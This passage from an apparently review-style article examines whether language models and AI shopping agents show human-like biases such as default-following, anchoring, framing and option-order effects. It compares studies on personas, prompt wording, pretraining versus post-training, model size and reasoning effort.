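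Testing models on new material avoids the problem of familiar wording. For *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov had an AI model write descriptions and prices for 100 products, such as chef's knives. They then asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version. A sentence before the question presented the purchase either as a pleasure or as a practical matter. All 12 models chose the premium version more often after the sentence about pleasure, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose it. No classic result existed for these products, so the models couldn't have been recalling one.

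Many of these sentences gave the model useful information. A user who is considering an upgrade probably does want the better knife. The cleanest comparison is between paying with a gift card and paying from a bank account, where the user keeps any unspent balance either way. The money is worth about the same, yet the gift card made the models choose the premium version 36 percent more often. Using new products rules out a remembered answer to a particular question, but Sun and colleagues took the idea from research on how people spend, so a model could still have learned the general pattern from that literature.

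### A sentence about personality

Bose also began some prompts with a persona, a one-sentence description of the character the model should adopt. The agreeable persona was warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, while the sceptical one was independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing. When the prompt named Asch's experiment, the agreeable persona raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity on the textbook task from 83 to 97 percent, and the sceptical persona eliminated it.

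This is hardly surprising, since telling a model to value group harmony more or less instructs it to agree with the group. The effect on framing is harder to explain. With the sceptical persona and a named experiment, the textbook gap went from 62 points to −32, so the model gambled more often when the prompt described gains than when it described losses. Anchoring on invented quantities hardly changed with either persona. If each persona just made the model more or less suggestible, the effects should have risen and fallen together.

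People are more likely to agree to a demanding request from someone who has just done them a favour. In one task that tested for this effect, gpt-oss-120B always agreed when given the agreeable persona, with or without the favour, and almost never agreed when given the sceptical one. The personas therefore hid any influence the favour might have had.

Personas also changed how often the model took part. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, it refused in 10 to 24 percent of trials without a persona, but in less than 5 percent with either persona. If refusals are excluded, the favouritism scores with and without a persona therefore come from differently selected sets of answers. Bose's software initially recorded the refusals as formatting errors because it did not recognise their curly apostrophes.

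Takenami and colleagues gave their buyer agents different levels of five standard personality traits, including agreeableness, and found no significant relationship between any trait and how much a high opening offer moved the price.

The choice of measure can also make a persona look more helpful than it is. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) uses this one:

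mitigation = |bias without persona| − |bias with persona|

For Bose's sceptical persona, this calculation gives an improvement of 62 − 32 = 30 points, but the model's choices still depended heavily on the wording, now in the opposite direction.

### How much of the effect is the wording of the test?

Even without a label or a persona, two researchers studying the same bias can get different results because they phrase the question differently. Pagliaro measured this in 2026 for a Bias Strength Index, testing eight models for eleven biases. According to Bose, Pagliaro found that for most biases, the wording of the prompt contributed more to the uncertainty in the result than random variation between trials did. Many effects that were statistically significant in an analysis of individual trials failed a stricter test based on the different versions of the prompt.

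An invented example shows how this can happen. A researcher writes five versions of a question and finds effects of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percentage points, an average of 15. With 200 trials per version in each condition, random variation between trials leaves a margin of error of about 4 points, so the effect looks secure. But the researcher wants to know about questions of this kind, and has a sample of only five:

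standard error = spread between versions / √(number of versions) = 15.8 / √5 ≈ 7.1 points

With so few versions, the margin of error is about 20 points, and the true average could be zero. Reducing that margin would require writing more versions rather than running more trials.

More detailed prompts do not reliably solve the problem either. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), extra detail improved models' resistance to availability bias by up to 14.9 percent but reduced their resistance to overattribution by up to 8.8 percent. Availability bias is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A ranking of models based on one prompt per bias may therefore change when someone rewrites the prompts.

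### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test of an agent's bias would use unpublished material and would not mention psychology. To test the effect of defaults, researchers could take several dozen checkout pages, written independently of one another, and change only which delivery option is preselected. They would count each page, not each click, as one observation. They would also test people on the same pages, because the classic human figures come from other questions and may not apply to new ones.

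The researchers would also need choices where the agent doesn't already strongly prefer one option. If it picks standard delivery 99 percent of the time when neither option is pre-ticked, pre-ticking standard can barely raise that rate, and pre-ticking premium may have too weak an effect to detect. Similarly, an anchoring test would need a quantity the model only partly knows, and a number that the prompt describes as random in one version and reliable in another.

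Researchers could then test whether recognition plays a part by adding the correct experiment's name to some prompts and a different experiment's name to others. If the effect appears without a name and stays the same with either one, it would be hard to dismiss as the model repeating a famous experiment. Researchers would have to test several models and report refusals separately. They should also test agents with the instructions developers actually use, since a single sentence about personality was enough to reverse the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B.

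## Are the causes the same as in people?

The causes are probably mostly different. Language models often respond to defaults, anchors and frames much as people do, but the usual explanations for people's responses, which involve effort, limited time and a dislike of losses, fit models poorly. Much of models' tendency to follow these cues seems to come from pretraining, and post-training changes when it appears and how strongly.

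If a person and an agent both leave premium delivery ticked, their behaviour is similar. The habit also has a similar function if both do so because preselected options are usually good enough and checking takes work. Their processes are similar only if the steps leading to the choice are alike, for instance if both treat giving up the faster delivery as a loss. Most experiments measure only behaviour, which many different processes could produce.

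### Why presentation sways people

People may keep a default to save effort. If so, they should keep it more often when switching takes more clicks or more thought. They may also read the default as a recommendation, in which case it should stop influencing them once they learn that someone set it at random or profits from it. Another possible explanation is loss aversion. If people treat the default as already theirs, they give more weight to the features they would lose by switching than to those they would gain. The default should then have a strong effect when each option is better in some respect, and no effect when the alternative is better in every respect.

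In one account of anchoring, people start at the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible value, so they usually stop too soon. Distraction and time pressure should make them stop even sooner. Another account is selective recall. Asking whether a river is longer than 2,000 miles brings to mind facts that fit a long river, and these facts shape the estimate. If so, thinking of reasons why the anchor is wrong should reduce its effect, and a number that people don't compare with the answer should have less effect.

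The standard account of framing is that people measure value from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost matters a little less than the one before. A square root has this shape. If λ is the extra weight people give to losses, then:

value of saving *x* lives = √*x*

value of losing *x* lives = −λ√*x*

Suppose people value outcomes in the disease problem by the square root of the number of lives, and multiply losses by a loss-aversion factor λ. Saving 200 people for certain then has a value of √200 ≈ 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 has a value of √600 / 3 ≈ 8.2, so the certain option has the higher value. When the wording is about deaths, losing 400 people for certain has a value of −20λ, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 has a value of about −16.3λ, so the gamble has the higher value. The preference reverses for any positive λ, so a chooser could show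 this framing effect without being loss averse.

Scarcity may make a product more appealing because people fear missing out, which should make them buy sooner, or because they infer that others found the product good and bought most of the stock. That inference should disappear if the shop explains that it received only three units.

### When a bias is the best policy

A bias can be worth having for a mind that pays for its time and computation. Resource-rational analysis, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths helped to develop, looks for the best way to decide once those costs count. Applied to anchoring, it treats each adjustment away from the anchor as a step that reduces the error but takes effort:

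total cost = remaining error + number of steps × cost of a step

Suppose a crossed-out price makes a shopper's first estimate of a bouquet's value $32 too high. Each step of thought halves the error and takes effort that the shopper values at $3. The error and effort add up to $19 after one step, $14 after two, $13 after three and $14 after four. The shopper should therefore stop after three steps, with an estimate still $4 too high. A tired shopper who values the effort of each step at $6 should stop after two, with an estimate $8 too high.

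This account predicts less anchoring when errors have worse consequences. In the 1974 wheel experiment, however, paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. This result counts against the simple version of the account, unless thinking longer would have done little to improve participants' estimates about the United Nations. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more broadly that people's biases and shortcuts serve them well in many situations, so whether to keep one in a model should depend on how well it performs.

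A language model doesn't get tired, and writing "keep premium" takes about as much computation as writing "switch to standard". But if developers reward short answers or cut off long runs during training, a model may learn to check less. Unticking a box on a web page also uses one of an agent's limited number of actions. The analysis could then describe what a model's habit is good for, even though the model feels no effort. The basket game gives a reason not to assume this, because several models opened far too many cells or none at all when each cell had a stated price.

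*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) uses dual-process theory, which separates fast, automatic judgement from slow deliberation, to interpret how 3,600 agents shopped in a mock grocery store. The paper calls the parallel with people functional rather than mechanistic, because the agents have neither the mental architecture nor the limits on effort that the theory assumes.

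### Where a model could get the same effects

Models could learn biases directly from human text, which records people's biased choices and describes experiments on these biases. Numbers and names that appear early in a document are also likely to appear again, for reasons unrelated to bias. A model that learns this pattern may give an answer close to an anchor, or keep a prefilled value, without copying a human mistake.

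Post-training could make models more deferential. Developers train models to use what the user provides, and human raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained this way may treat a ticked box, a suggested answer or a number in the question as something to follow.

Position and labels can also produce an apparent bias. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B in two-player games and found that the order of the action labels influenced the pretrained version most. The instruction-tuned version responded about equally to the order and to preferences stated in the prompt, though both effects together were weaker. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models'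 moral judgements do not hold up. People show order effects too, but none of the human explanations above predicts that changing labels would matter so much.

### Swapping the training data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) made the most direct attempt to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two open models, OLMo-7B (associated with the Tulu-2 instruction data) and T5-11B (associated with Flan), each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, producing 12 models.

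They then measured 32 biases, 30 of them from a set of management questions by Malberg and colleagues. Positive scores again mean a shift in the human direction, and the maximum is 1. The table gives the average score across the three seeds for three of the biases, with the lowest and highest seed scores in brackets.

| Model and instruction data | Anchoring | Framing | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
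| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.14) | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.66) | −0.23 (−0.53 to 0.27) |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.58) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.03) |
| T5, Flan | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) | 0.19 (−0.01 to 0.52) |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.18 (−0.01 to 0.29) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.04) |

The framing effect is large in OLMo and small in T5, whichever data the models were later trained on. Anchoring also varies with the pretrained model, but less strongly, and OLMo's averages are too close to zero to count as an effect under the researchers' threshold of 0.088. Status quo bias does not show this pattern. In OLMo trained on Tulu-2, it changed sign between random seeds, so a single training run would not have measured it reliably.

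To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which grouping put similar models together. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which they averaged over all models:

silhouette = (distance to the other group − distance within own group) / larger of the two

Grouping the models by pretraining gave a separation score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and an average of 0.014 for random groups. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction tuning makes minor adjustments. The ranking supports the claim about pretraining, but the highest possible score is 1, so the two sets of models overlap heavily even when grouped by pretraining.

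There are other reasons to be cautious about calling the adjustments minor. To save computing power, the team trained only a small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The original Flan-T5, which started from the same pretrained model, scored 0.86 on status quo bias and 0.44 on framing, while the replicas averaged 0.19 and 0.11. The amount or method of later training may therefore matter a great deal.

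"Pretraining" also covers more than the text a model learned from. T5 and OLMo differ in size and design, and either difference could make their biases diverge. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are more alike. Grouping by pretraining again did better, at 0.096 against 0.014. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the right split would turn up by chance one time in ten, which is too often for this comparison to pass the usual 5 percent test.

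All these models are small and old. The OLMo and T5 versions answered only about half of a standard set of multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly, and the 12 trained models had none of the reinforcement learning used to train current agents. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining can have a lasting effect on a bias such as framing, but weak evidence about how much later training matters in a modern shopping agent.

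A tendency that a model acquires in pretraining can be the opposite of the human one. In OLMo with Tulu-2, the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they own, was strongly reversed with every seed (−0.55 on average).

### Does post-training create biases?

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same group, suggested that tuning can strengthen a human-like bias. It tested the certainty effect, people's extra liking for a sure thing. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000, although the second pair only divides both probabilities by four. The researchers measured how much more often a model chose the $3,000 option when it was certain. The difference was 0 in the original GPT-3, 24 percentage points in a version tuned on instructions,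 and 67 points in one also trained on human feedback. In Mistral 7B, it rose from 3 to 29 points after tuning.

However, a pretrained model may score zero because it has little ability to interpret the question and chooses at random. The increase also doesn't occur in every model. In OLMo, instruction tuning moved the certainty effect from 0 to −13 points, the opposite direction from the effect in people.

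In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) examined the insides of models as well as their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer. They used four kinds of cue, including an irrelevant fact about the wrong option. In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the cue reversed 69 to 92 percent of the switched answers. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 percent.

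Those heads already existed after pretraining. When the researchers copied some of the heads' pretrained weights into a tuned model, it followed cues about as much as before, so those weights do not explain the difference between the pretrained and tuned models. The apparent effect of post-training also depended on the test format. Pretrained models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so there were few correct answers for cues to change. In plain text, which both kinds of model can process, tuning reduced cue-following in four of six model families.

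Even so, later training affected how strongly models followed cues. A pretrained Llama model began to follow cues in chat format after about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering users, none of which contained a cue, and it did so to the same degree as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The final stage of reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. Susceptibility also varied with the training recipe, as Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama was about 15 points less susceptible than another model built on the same base. This suggests that the mechanism comes from pretraining and that post-training switches it on and adjusts it, though the evidence concerns suggested answers and similar hints, not ticked boxes or stock messages.

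A third line of evidence comes from models' favourite answers. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models to choose at random from thousands of categories, then repeated each question inside everyday scenarios. One model always chose the monarch when asked for a popular butterfly, and still did so in 93 percent of the scenarios. It chose 42 as a random number 73 percent of the time, but only 13 percent in the scenarios. They traced both kinds of preference through OLMo-3-7B's training. Between pretraining and the final model, the share of questions with a favourite that survived rewording rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 percent, while the share with a favourite that depended on the wording rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent.

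Post-training can also create a preference. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct had no bias towards harmless options until it was trained on pairs of better and worse chat responses. A sister model went through the same stages, but its pairs were ranked on reasoning instead of chat behaviour, and it never acquired the bias. The behaviour that training rewards seems to matter more than the type of training.

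*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that post-trained models predicted people's responses less well than their pretrained versions in almost every comparison. The study assembled experimental records from 208,021 people and measured how much probability models gave to each person's actual responses. The effects were small (average *d* of 0.07 to 0.14), but among instruction-tuned Qwen models the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

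This is compatible with post-training enlarging a bias. Suppose 60 percent of people keep a default. A model with no bias would give keeping it a probability of 50 percent, and would score 0.69 on the measure that Binz and colleagues used, where lower is better. A model that exaggerated the human bias to 99 percent would score 1.85, so it would match people less well than the unbiased model.

### Do the human explanations fit?

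Effort is the easiest explanation to test for defaults, and *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) in effect removed any effort saved by keeping the default. Seven models played one round of two group games, deciding how many tokens to take from a shared pool in one and how many to contribute to a common project in the other. The prompt included a prefilled number, but the model had to write a number whether it kept that one or not, so keeping it saved no work. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly and compared it with the probability in a version that had no default.

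They also varied the sentence after the number. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, being the default added to an option's probability.

| Sentence after the prefilled number | Taking from the pool | Contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected for you; you can change it | 53 | 41 |
| Prefilled; keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
| Shown by default; select whatever number you prefer | 42 | 15 |
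| The system suggests it; choose your preferred number | 70 | 32 |

Defaults clearly influence models even when effort plays no part. The idea that models treat a default as an implied recommendation explains this only slightly better than effort does. If it were right, an explicit suggestion from the system should have the strongest effect, but in the contribution game it had a weaker effect than the neutral wording. The sentence that most emphasised freedom to choose weakened the default in both games, which looks more like models obeying the latest instruction. However, the four sentences differ in several ways, so the cause remains uncertain. Montero-Porras and colleagues leave open whether the models were anchoring, following instructions or reproducing a regularity in their training data.

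The results for individual models make a general attachment to defaults unlikely. Llama 3.3 had a 99 percent probability of accepting a default of 18 tokens under the neutral wording and a 0 percent probability under the permissive wording. It almost never accepted a default of 26, a number that is hard to justify under any strategy in that game. In an earlier study, people also moved towards the default in their first round, and the models' shifts were at least as large. People and models can therefore have similar average shifts but differ greatly in how sensitive they are to wording.

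Loss aversion is no better an explanation. GPT-4o showed almost none when Yechiam and Tarabeih gave it nothing to read, yet it accepted every default in the basket game. Those defaults were good advice, so loss aversion may still play a part elsewhere, but it evidently wasn't necessary for GPT-4o to accept them.

Anchoring usually shifts models' answers in the same direction as people's, but the size of the effect ranges from well below the human figure to well above it. Whether a model considers the credibility of a hint is better evidence of the cause than the size of the effect. In a test by Gupta and colleagues, a user named an option after saying they knew nothing about the topic and were almost certainly wrong. Gemma 2 2B chose that option 71 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent without the cue. The test did not include people, but simple copying predicts this response, while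 adjustment and sensible use of hints do not. However, Gemma 2 2B is a very small model, and GPT models have distinguished between expert and irrelevant sources in other tests.

Studies disagree most about framing. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models from around 2025 five questions on each of six biases from the same management battery. The models showed anchoring in the same direction as people (0.16), but their framing effect was reliably reversed (−0.34). The average effect for loss aversion was even more negative (−0.59), but results varied too much across the five questions to be sure it was reversed.

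These signs may be wrong. Kraishan subtracts the answer to the neutral question from the answer to the manipulated one, then multiplies by the benchmark's direction marker. Itzhak and colleagues print the benchmark's formula with the subtraction in the opposite order. If Kraishan used the marker unchanged, the framing effect was in the human direction and the anchoring effect was reversed, which would also be strange. The two papers do not settle which is right. Chandramouli and Gernand found large framing effects in the human direction in similar models, so Kraishan's result is not yet a reason to think that framing affects models in the opposite direction from people.

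People and models differ more clearly on the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is plainly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that people showed the effect, while language models set up as "digital twins" of individual people did not. Conversely, Cheung and colleagues found that models had a tendency to answer "no" that people lacked. Both results would be surprising if models simply absorbed human decision-making as a whole.

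The scarcity results give little support to the idea that agents, like people, favour scarce products because they infer quality from demand or fear missing out. GPT-4o favoured products with a printed serial number at least as often as products with low stock, so it hardly needed to infer quality from demand. Low stock did make agents more willing to buy on weak evidence, which resembles fear of missing out. But an agent told to get the best match without bothering the user might hurry for the user's sake.

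### Experiments that would tell the causes apart

Changing one feature of a checkout page at a time could separate several explanations of defaults, because they predict different results.

| Change to the page | If the agent saves effort | If it infers a recommendation | If it repeats what the page mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching takes five clicks instead of one | Stronger default | No change | No change |
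| A note says the shop ticked the box at random | No change | Weaker default | No change |
| Neither box is ticked, but the page mentions premium twice | No preference | No preference | Premium favoured |

To test for loss aversion, researchers could add a delivery option that is both faster and cheaper than the default. If an agent leaves the default only for this option, it is weighing gains against losses, or at least acting as if it were. If it still keeps the default, it must have another reason, such as not having treated delivery as a decision.

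Researchers should also test pretrained and post-trained versions of one model on the same pages, in a format both can handle. If the pretrained version already favours the ticked box, post-training cannot be the original source of the preference. If the preference appears only after post-training, researchers could vary the training data to find which examples produce it, as the comparison of harmlessness preferences did.

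### Are the biases inherited?

Some evidence supports the view that the causes are the same. The framing effects in OLMo and T5 persisted after a complete change of instruction data, and the cue-following heads existed before any assistant training. Models learned from text full of human choices. They also shift towards the behaviour of people in a study they have just read about, so human text can lead models to make human-like choices.

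The argument against shared causes is that pretraining can give a model a bias without the model copying it from people. Reusing earlier words and numbers helps predict any text, even text by perfectly rational writers, and this habit could produce both anchoring and default effects. Some tendencies that come from pretraining are the opposite of people's, and post-training can add others or make existing ones depend on a single sentence.

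Inheritance from people is therefore a reasonable hypothesis for the origin of particular effects, most plausibly framing. It is a poor explanation of default effects in agents, because models respond strongly to defaults even though accepting them saves no effort, and no experiment has yet traced this response to human choices in the training text. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by pretraining two otherwise identical models, one of them on text with people's biased choices and descriptions of bias experiments removed. If both models still kept the pre-ticked box equally often, the tendency would have come from something other than the removed text.

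## Do larger models and longer reasoning reduce the effects?

Larger models and longer reasoning sometimes reduce the effects. Longer reasoning usually weakens the effects of pre-ticked boxes and option order, but it doesn't reliably weaken anchoring, and it can make a model follow a favourable label more often. Larger and newer models are more consistent on problems they can solve by calculation, but the results conflict on other problems.

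The findings conflict partly because "more capable" can mean more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more reasoning effort or a newer generation. Comparisons of reasoning effort are the cleanest, because researchers can change that setting while keeping the model the same. Model size, or the number of parameters, is harder to study because most companies don't publish it, so researchers have to compare a company's flagship with its cheaper model. A new generation usually brings new data, new training methods and a new design together, so a difference between generations can't be traced to any one of them.

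### A grocery shop with reasoning on and off

Halimeh and colleagues ran the most direct test of ticked boxes, using a mock grocery shop they built. They asked each of 3,600 agents to buy food for a meal with friends. Each agent opened the shop's website and chose between two products in each of six categories, such as bread, milk and coffee. It could then revise its order on a summary page before confirming. The agents made 21,600 choices in total.

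The agents ran on the flagship and the smaller model from each of three companies, with reasoning either off or set to high. A third of the agents saw plain pages, another third saw pages with one product in each pair preselected, and the rest saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers counterbalanced which product was preselected or labelled, so agents that ignored the preselection or label would choose the marked product half the time on average.

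Agents kept the preselected product about 92 percent of the time without reasoning and 86 percent with high reasoning. They chose the product with the satisfaction label 96 percent of the time without reasoning and 98 percent with it. The table gives the estimates for each model, some of them calculated from the published coefficients.

| Model | Preselected, no reasoning | Preselected, high reasoning | Labelled, no reasoning | Labelled, high reasoning |
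|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

Individual models differed widely from the average. High reasoning removed the default's effect in Gemini 3.5 Flash, cut it by about a third in GPT-5.4 and changed it little in the other four models. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for almost two thirds of the total fall. Its score of 48 percent doesn't mean it chose at random, because an agent that always picked the same bread, ticked or not, would score 50 percent in a counterbalanced test.

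GPT-5.4 Mini accounted for most of the rise in how often models chose the product with the satisfaction label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already chose that product every time, so its rate could not rise, and GPT-5.4's rate fell very slightly.

Halimeh and colleagues had predicted both changes from dual-process theory. They reasoned that deliberation should override the automatic influence of a ticked box, but give more weight to a message that only works if the agent considers it. They conclude that reasoning shifts agents' susceptibility from one kind of cue to another instead of reducing it. But on average, reasoning changed the two rates by only 6 and 2 points, and at high reasoning both cues still raised a product's chance of selection by more than 35 points.

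To check that the reasoning setting worked, the researchers had the models count letters in real and invented words. Accuracy rose from 80 percent without reasoning to 99 percent with it. This confirms that the models reasoned more, but they may not have reasoned about the ticked box.

Following the satisfaction label may also have been sensible. The page showed only a picture and a brief description of each product, and the request contained nothing about price or quality. Other customers' satisfaction was therefore one of the few useful facts available to an agent buying dinner for a stranger, and the rise from 96 to 98 percent could reflect slightly better use of information. A ticked box gives an agent much less reason to prefer a product, so the fall from 92 to 86 percent is easier to interpret as an improvement.

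The researchers adapted the task from a German experiment in which both cues also influenced people, though less strongly than they influenced the agents. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly less susceptible to the default, but the relationship was inconsistent. Comparing people who differ in this trait is also a much weaker test than switching reasoning on and off in one model.

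### Did size matter in the grocery shop?

Halimeh and colleagues also pooled results for the three flagships and, separately, for the three small models. The default multiplied the odds of choosing a product by 15.9 in the small models and by 4.6 in the flagships. The satisfaction label had a larger effect in the flagships, with an odds ratio of 107.6, compared with 17.6 in the small models.

These ratios make the groups look further apart than their choices were. The fitted coefficients imply that, without reasoning, small models kept the default about 94 percent of the time and flagships about 88 percent. The implied rates for choosing the labelled product were about 92 percent for small models and 99 percent for flagships. A few percentage points make a large difference to the odds when rates are close to 100 percent. The odds are 11.5 at 92 percent and 99 at 99 percent.

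When a model chose the marked product every time, the odds have no finite value, so the estimate depends partly on the statistical method's assumptions. This affects the estimates for the labelled product with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the default with Claude Haiku 4.5, and both estimates influence the pooled figures.

The researchers made no prediction about size and describe these results as exploratory. With reasoning off, the difference between the larger and smaller model was in the same direction in all three pairs for both cues, which is some evidence that size matters. But if size made no difference, the three pairs would still agree on a given cue one time in four. Only the two OpenAI models share a version number, so the comparison also mixes size with generation. With high reasoning, the gap on defaults was wider, at about 75 percent for flagships and 93 percent for small models, again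 largely because of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### The order of options

The position of an answer in a list normally says nothing about whether it is correct, so it is a good test of cues without content. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models a standard set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They ran the set four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, C and D, and measured the difference in accuracy:

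position gap = accuracy at the best position − accuracy at the worst position

The table shows the gap in percentage points for six of the models, without a separate thinking mode.

| Model | Answering immediately | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion parameters) | 8.1 | 1.5 |
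| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model greatly reduces the bias. The right-hand column supports this, but when models had to answer immediately, Qwen3 235B had a larger gap than much smaller versions. Reasoning reduced the gap more consistently than size did. Turning on thinking mode also reduced the gap for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, while DeepSeek-V4's gap was already small without it.

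The gap also depended on language. With step-by-step reasoning on the questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points, compared with 2.2 for DeepSeek-V4. Testing only in English can therefore make a leading model look much more consistent than it is.

The measure also favours models that can answer more of the questions, because position can only affect the answers they have to guess. Larger models can answer more questions, so their gap could shrink even if they were just as likely to choose by position when guessing. An agent choosing between two similar bouquets also has no clear answer to rely on.

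*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested newer models on moral questions at several reasoning settings, and separated the effect of answer order from a preference for the word "yes" or "no". It reports that the order effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved with a large reasoning budget, from 0.127 to 0.061 on the study's scale. In Claude Opus 5 it fell from 0.094 to 0.017 at the maximum setting. The word preference also shrank in Opus 5, but stayed about the same in Sonnet 4.6. The newer Sonnet 5 had a word preference similar in size to Sonnet 4.6's, but in the opposite direction.

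Order can matter more when an agent searches for its own evidence. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) asked ten models questions about fictional people and events, such as who directed an invented symposium in 2003. The first page of search results contained one document supporting the correct name, one supporting a wrong name, and one irrelevant document. They swapped the order of the two supporting documents and measured how much more often the agent gave the wrong name when the document supporting it came first.

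Some models often declined to choose between the names, which hides their susceptibility, since a refusal never counts as a wrong answer. A rough correction is to divide the effect by the share of runs in which the model chose:

corrected effect = effect / (1 − share of runs without a choice)

This assumes that refusals are equally common in both orders.

| Model | Effect of order (points) | Runs without a choice | Corrected effect (points) |
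|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smaller) | 33.0 | 41% | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (larger) | 45.5 | 8% | 49 |

The larger GPT-5.6 model looks clearly more susceptible than the smaller one before the correction, but slightly less susceptible after it. The correction also turns a tiny improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 into a large one. Opus 5 remains more susceptible than Sonnet 5, a smaller model from the same generation.

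The agents had only three actions, enough to search once and open two documents. An agent that opened both relevant documents had one source for each name and no obvious way to decide between them. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the correct one in only 58 of 200 runs, and in those it never gave the wrong name. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 runs but still gave the wrong name in 69 percent of them. The same effect can thus come from stopping too early or from using the documents' order to choose between them.

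When Xiao and Yu supplied all the relevant documents in full, they found no detectable order effect in nine of the ten models. In their published example, three of those documents supported the correct name and two supported the wrong one, so the evidence was no longer evenly split.

Larger models were also no quicker to abandon a failing approach. The researchers gave some agents a record of ten fruitless searches and others a neutral record of the same length. The record of fruitless searches lowered the share of agents that switched to a productive approach by 15 percentage points for Opus 5, 8 for Sonnet 5 and 6.7 for Haiku 4.5.

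### Preferences and beliefs in older models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, compared model size and generation separately and found that the trend depends on the kind of question. They chose a large recent model, a smaller one and an older one from each of four families, and had each model answer 16 classic questions 100 times. Six questions concerned preferences, such as how to choose between gambles. The other ten, which included anchoring, concerned beliefs, such as how to estimate a probability.

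One of the preference questions is a true framing test. In one version, the chooser has received $1,000 and can take another $500 for certain or gamble on winning $1,000 or nothing. In the other, the chooser has received $2,000 and can give up $500 for certain or gamble on losing $1,000 or nothing. The certain option leaves the same amount either way:

1,000 + 500 = 2,000 − 500 = 1,500

The gamble leaves a person with either $1,000 or $2,000 in both versions. Most people take the certain option when the choice is worded as winning money, but gamble when it is worded as losing money.

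Larger or newer models gave fewer rational answers to the preference questions and more to the belief questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power helped models find correct answers, but they didn't test either explanation. Six preference questions are also a small sample. The increase in human-like answers with model size was not statistically significant, although the fall in rational answers was. The OpenAI comparison treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, but GPT-4o came later, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size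 from that of generation.

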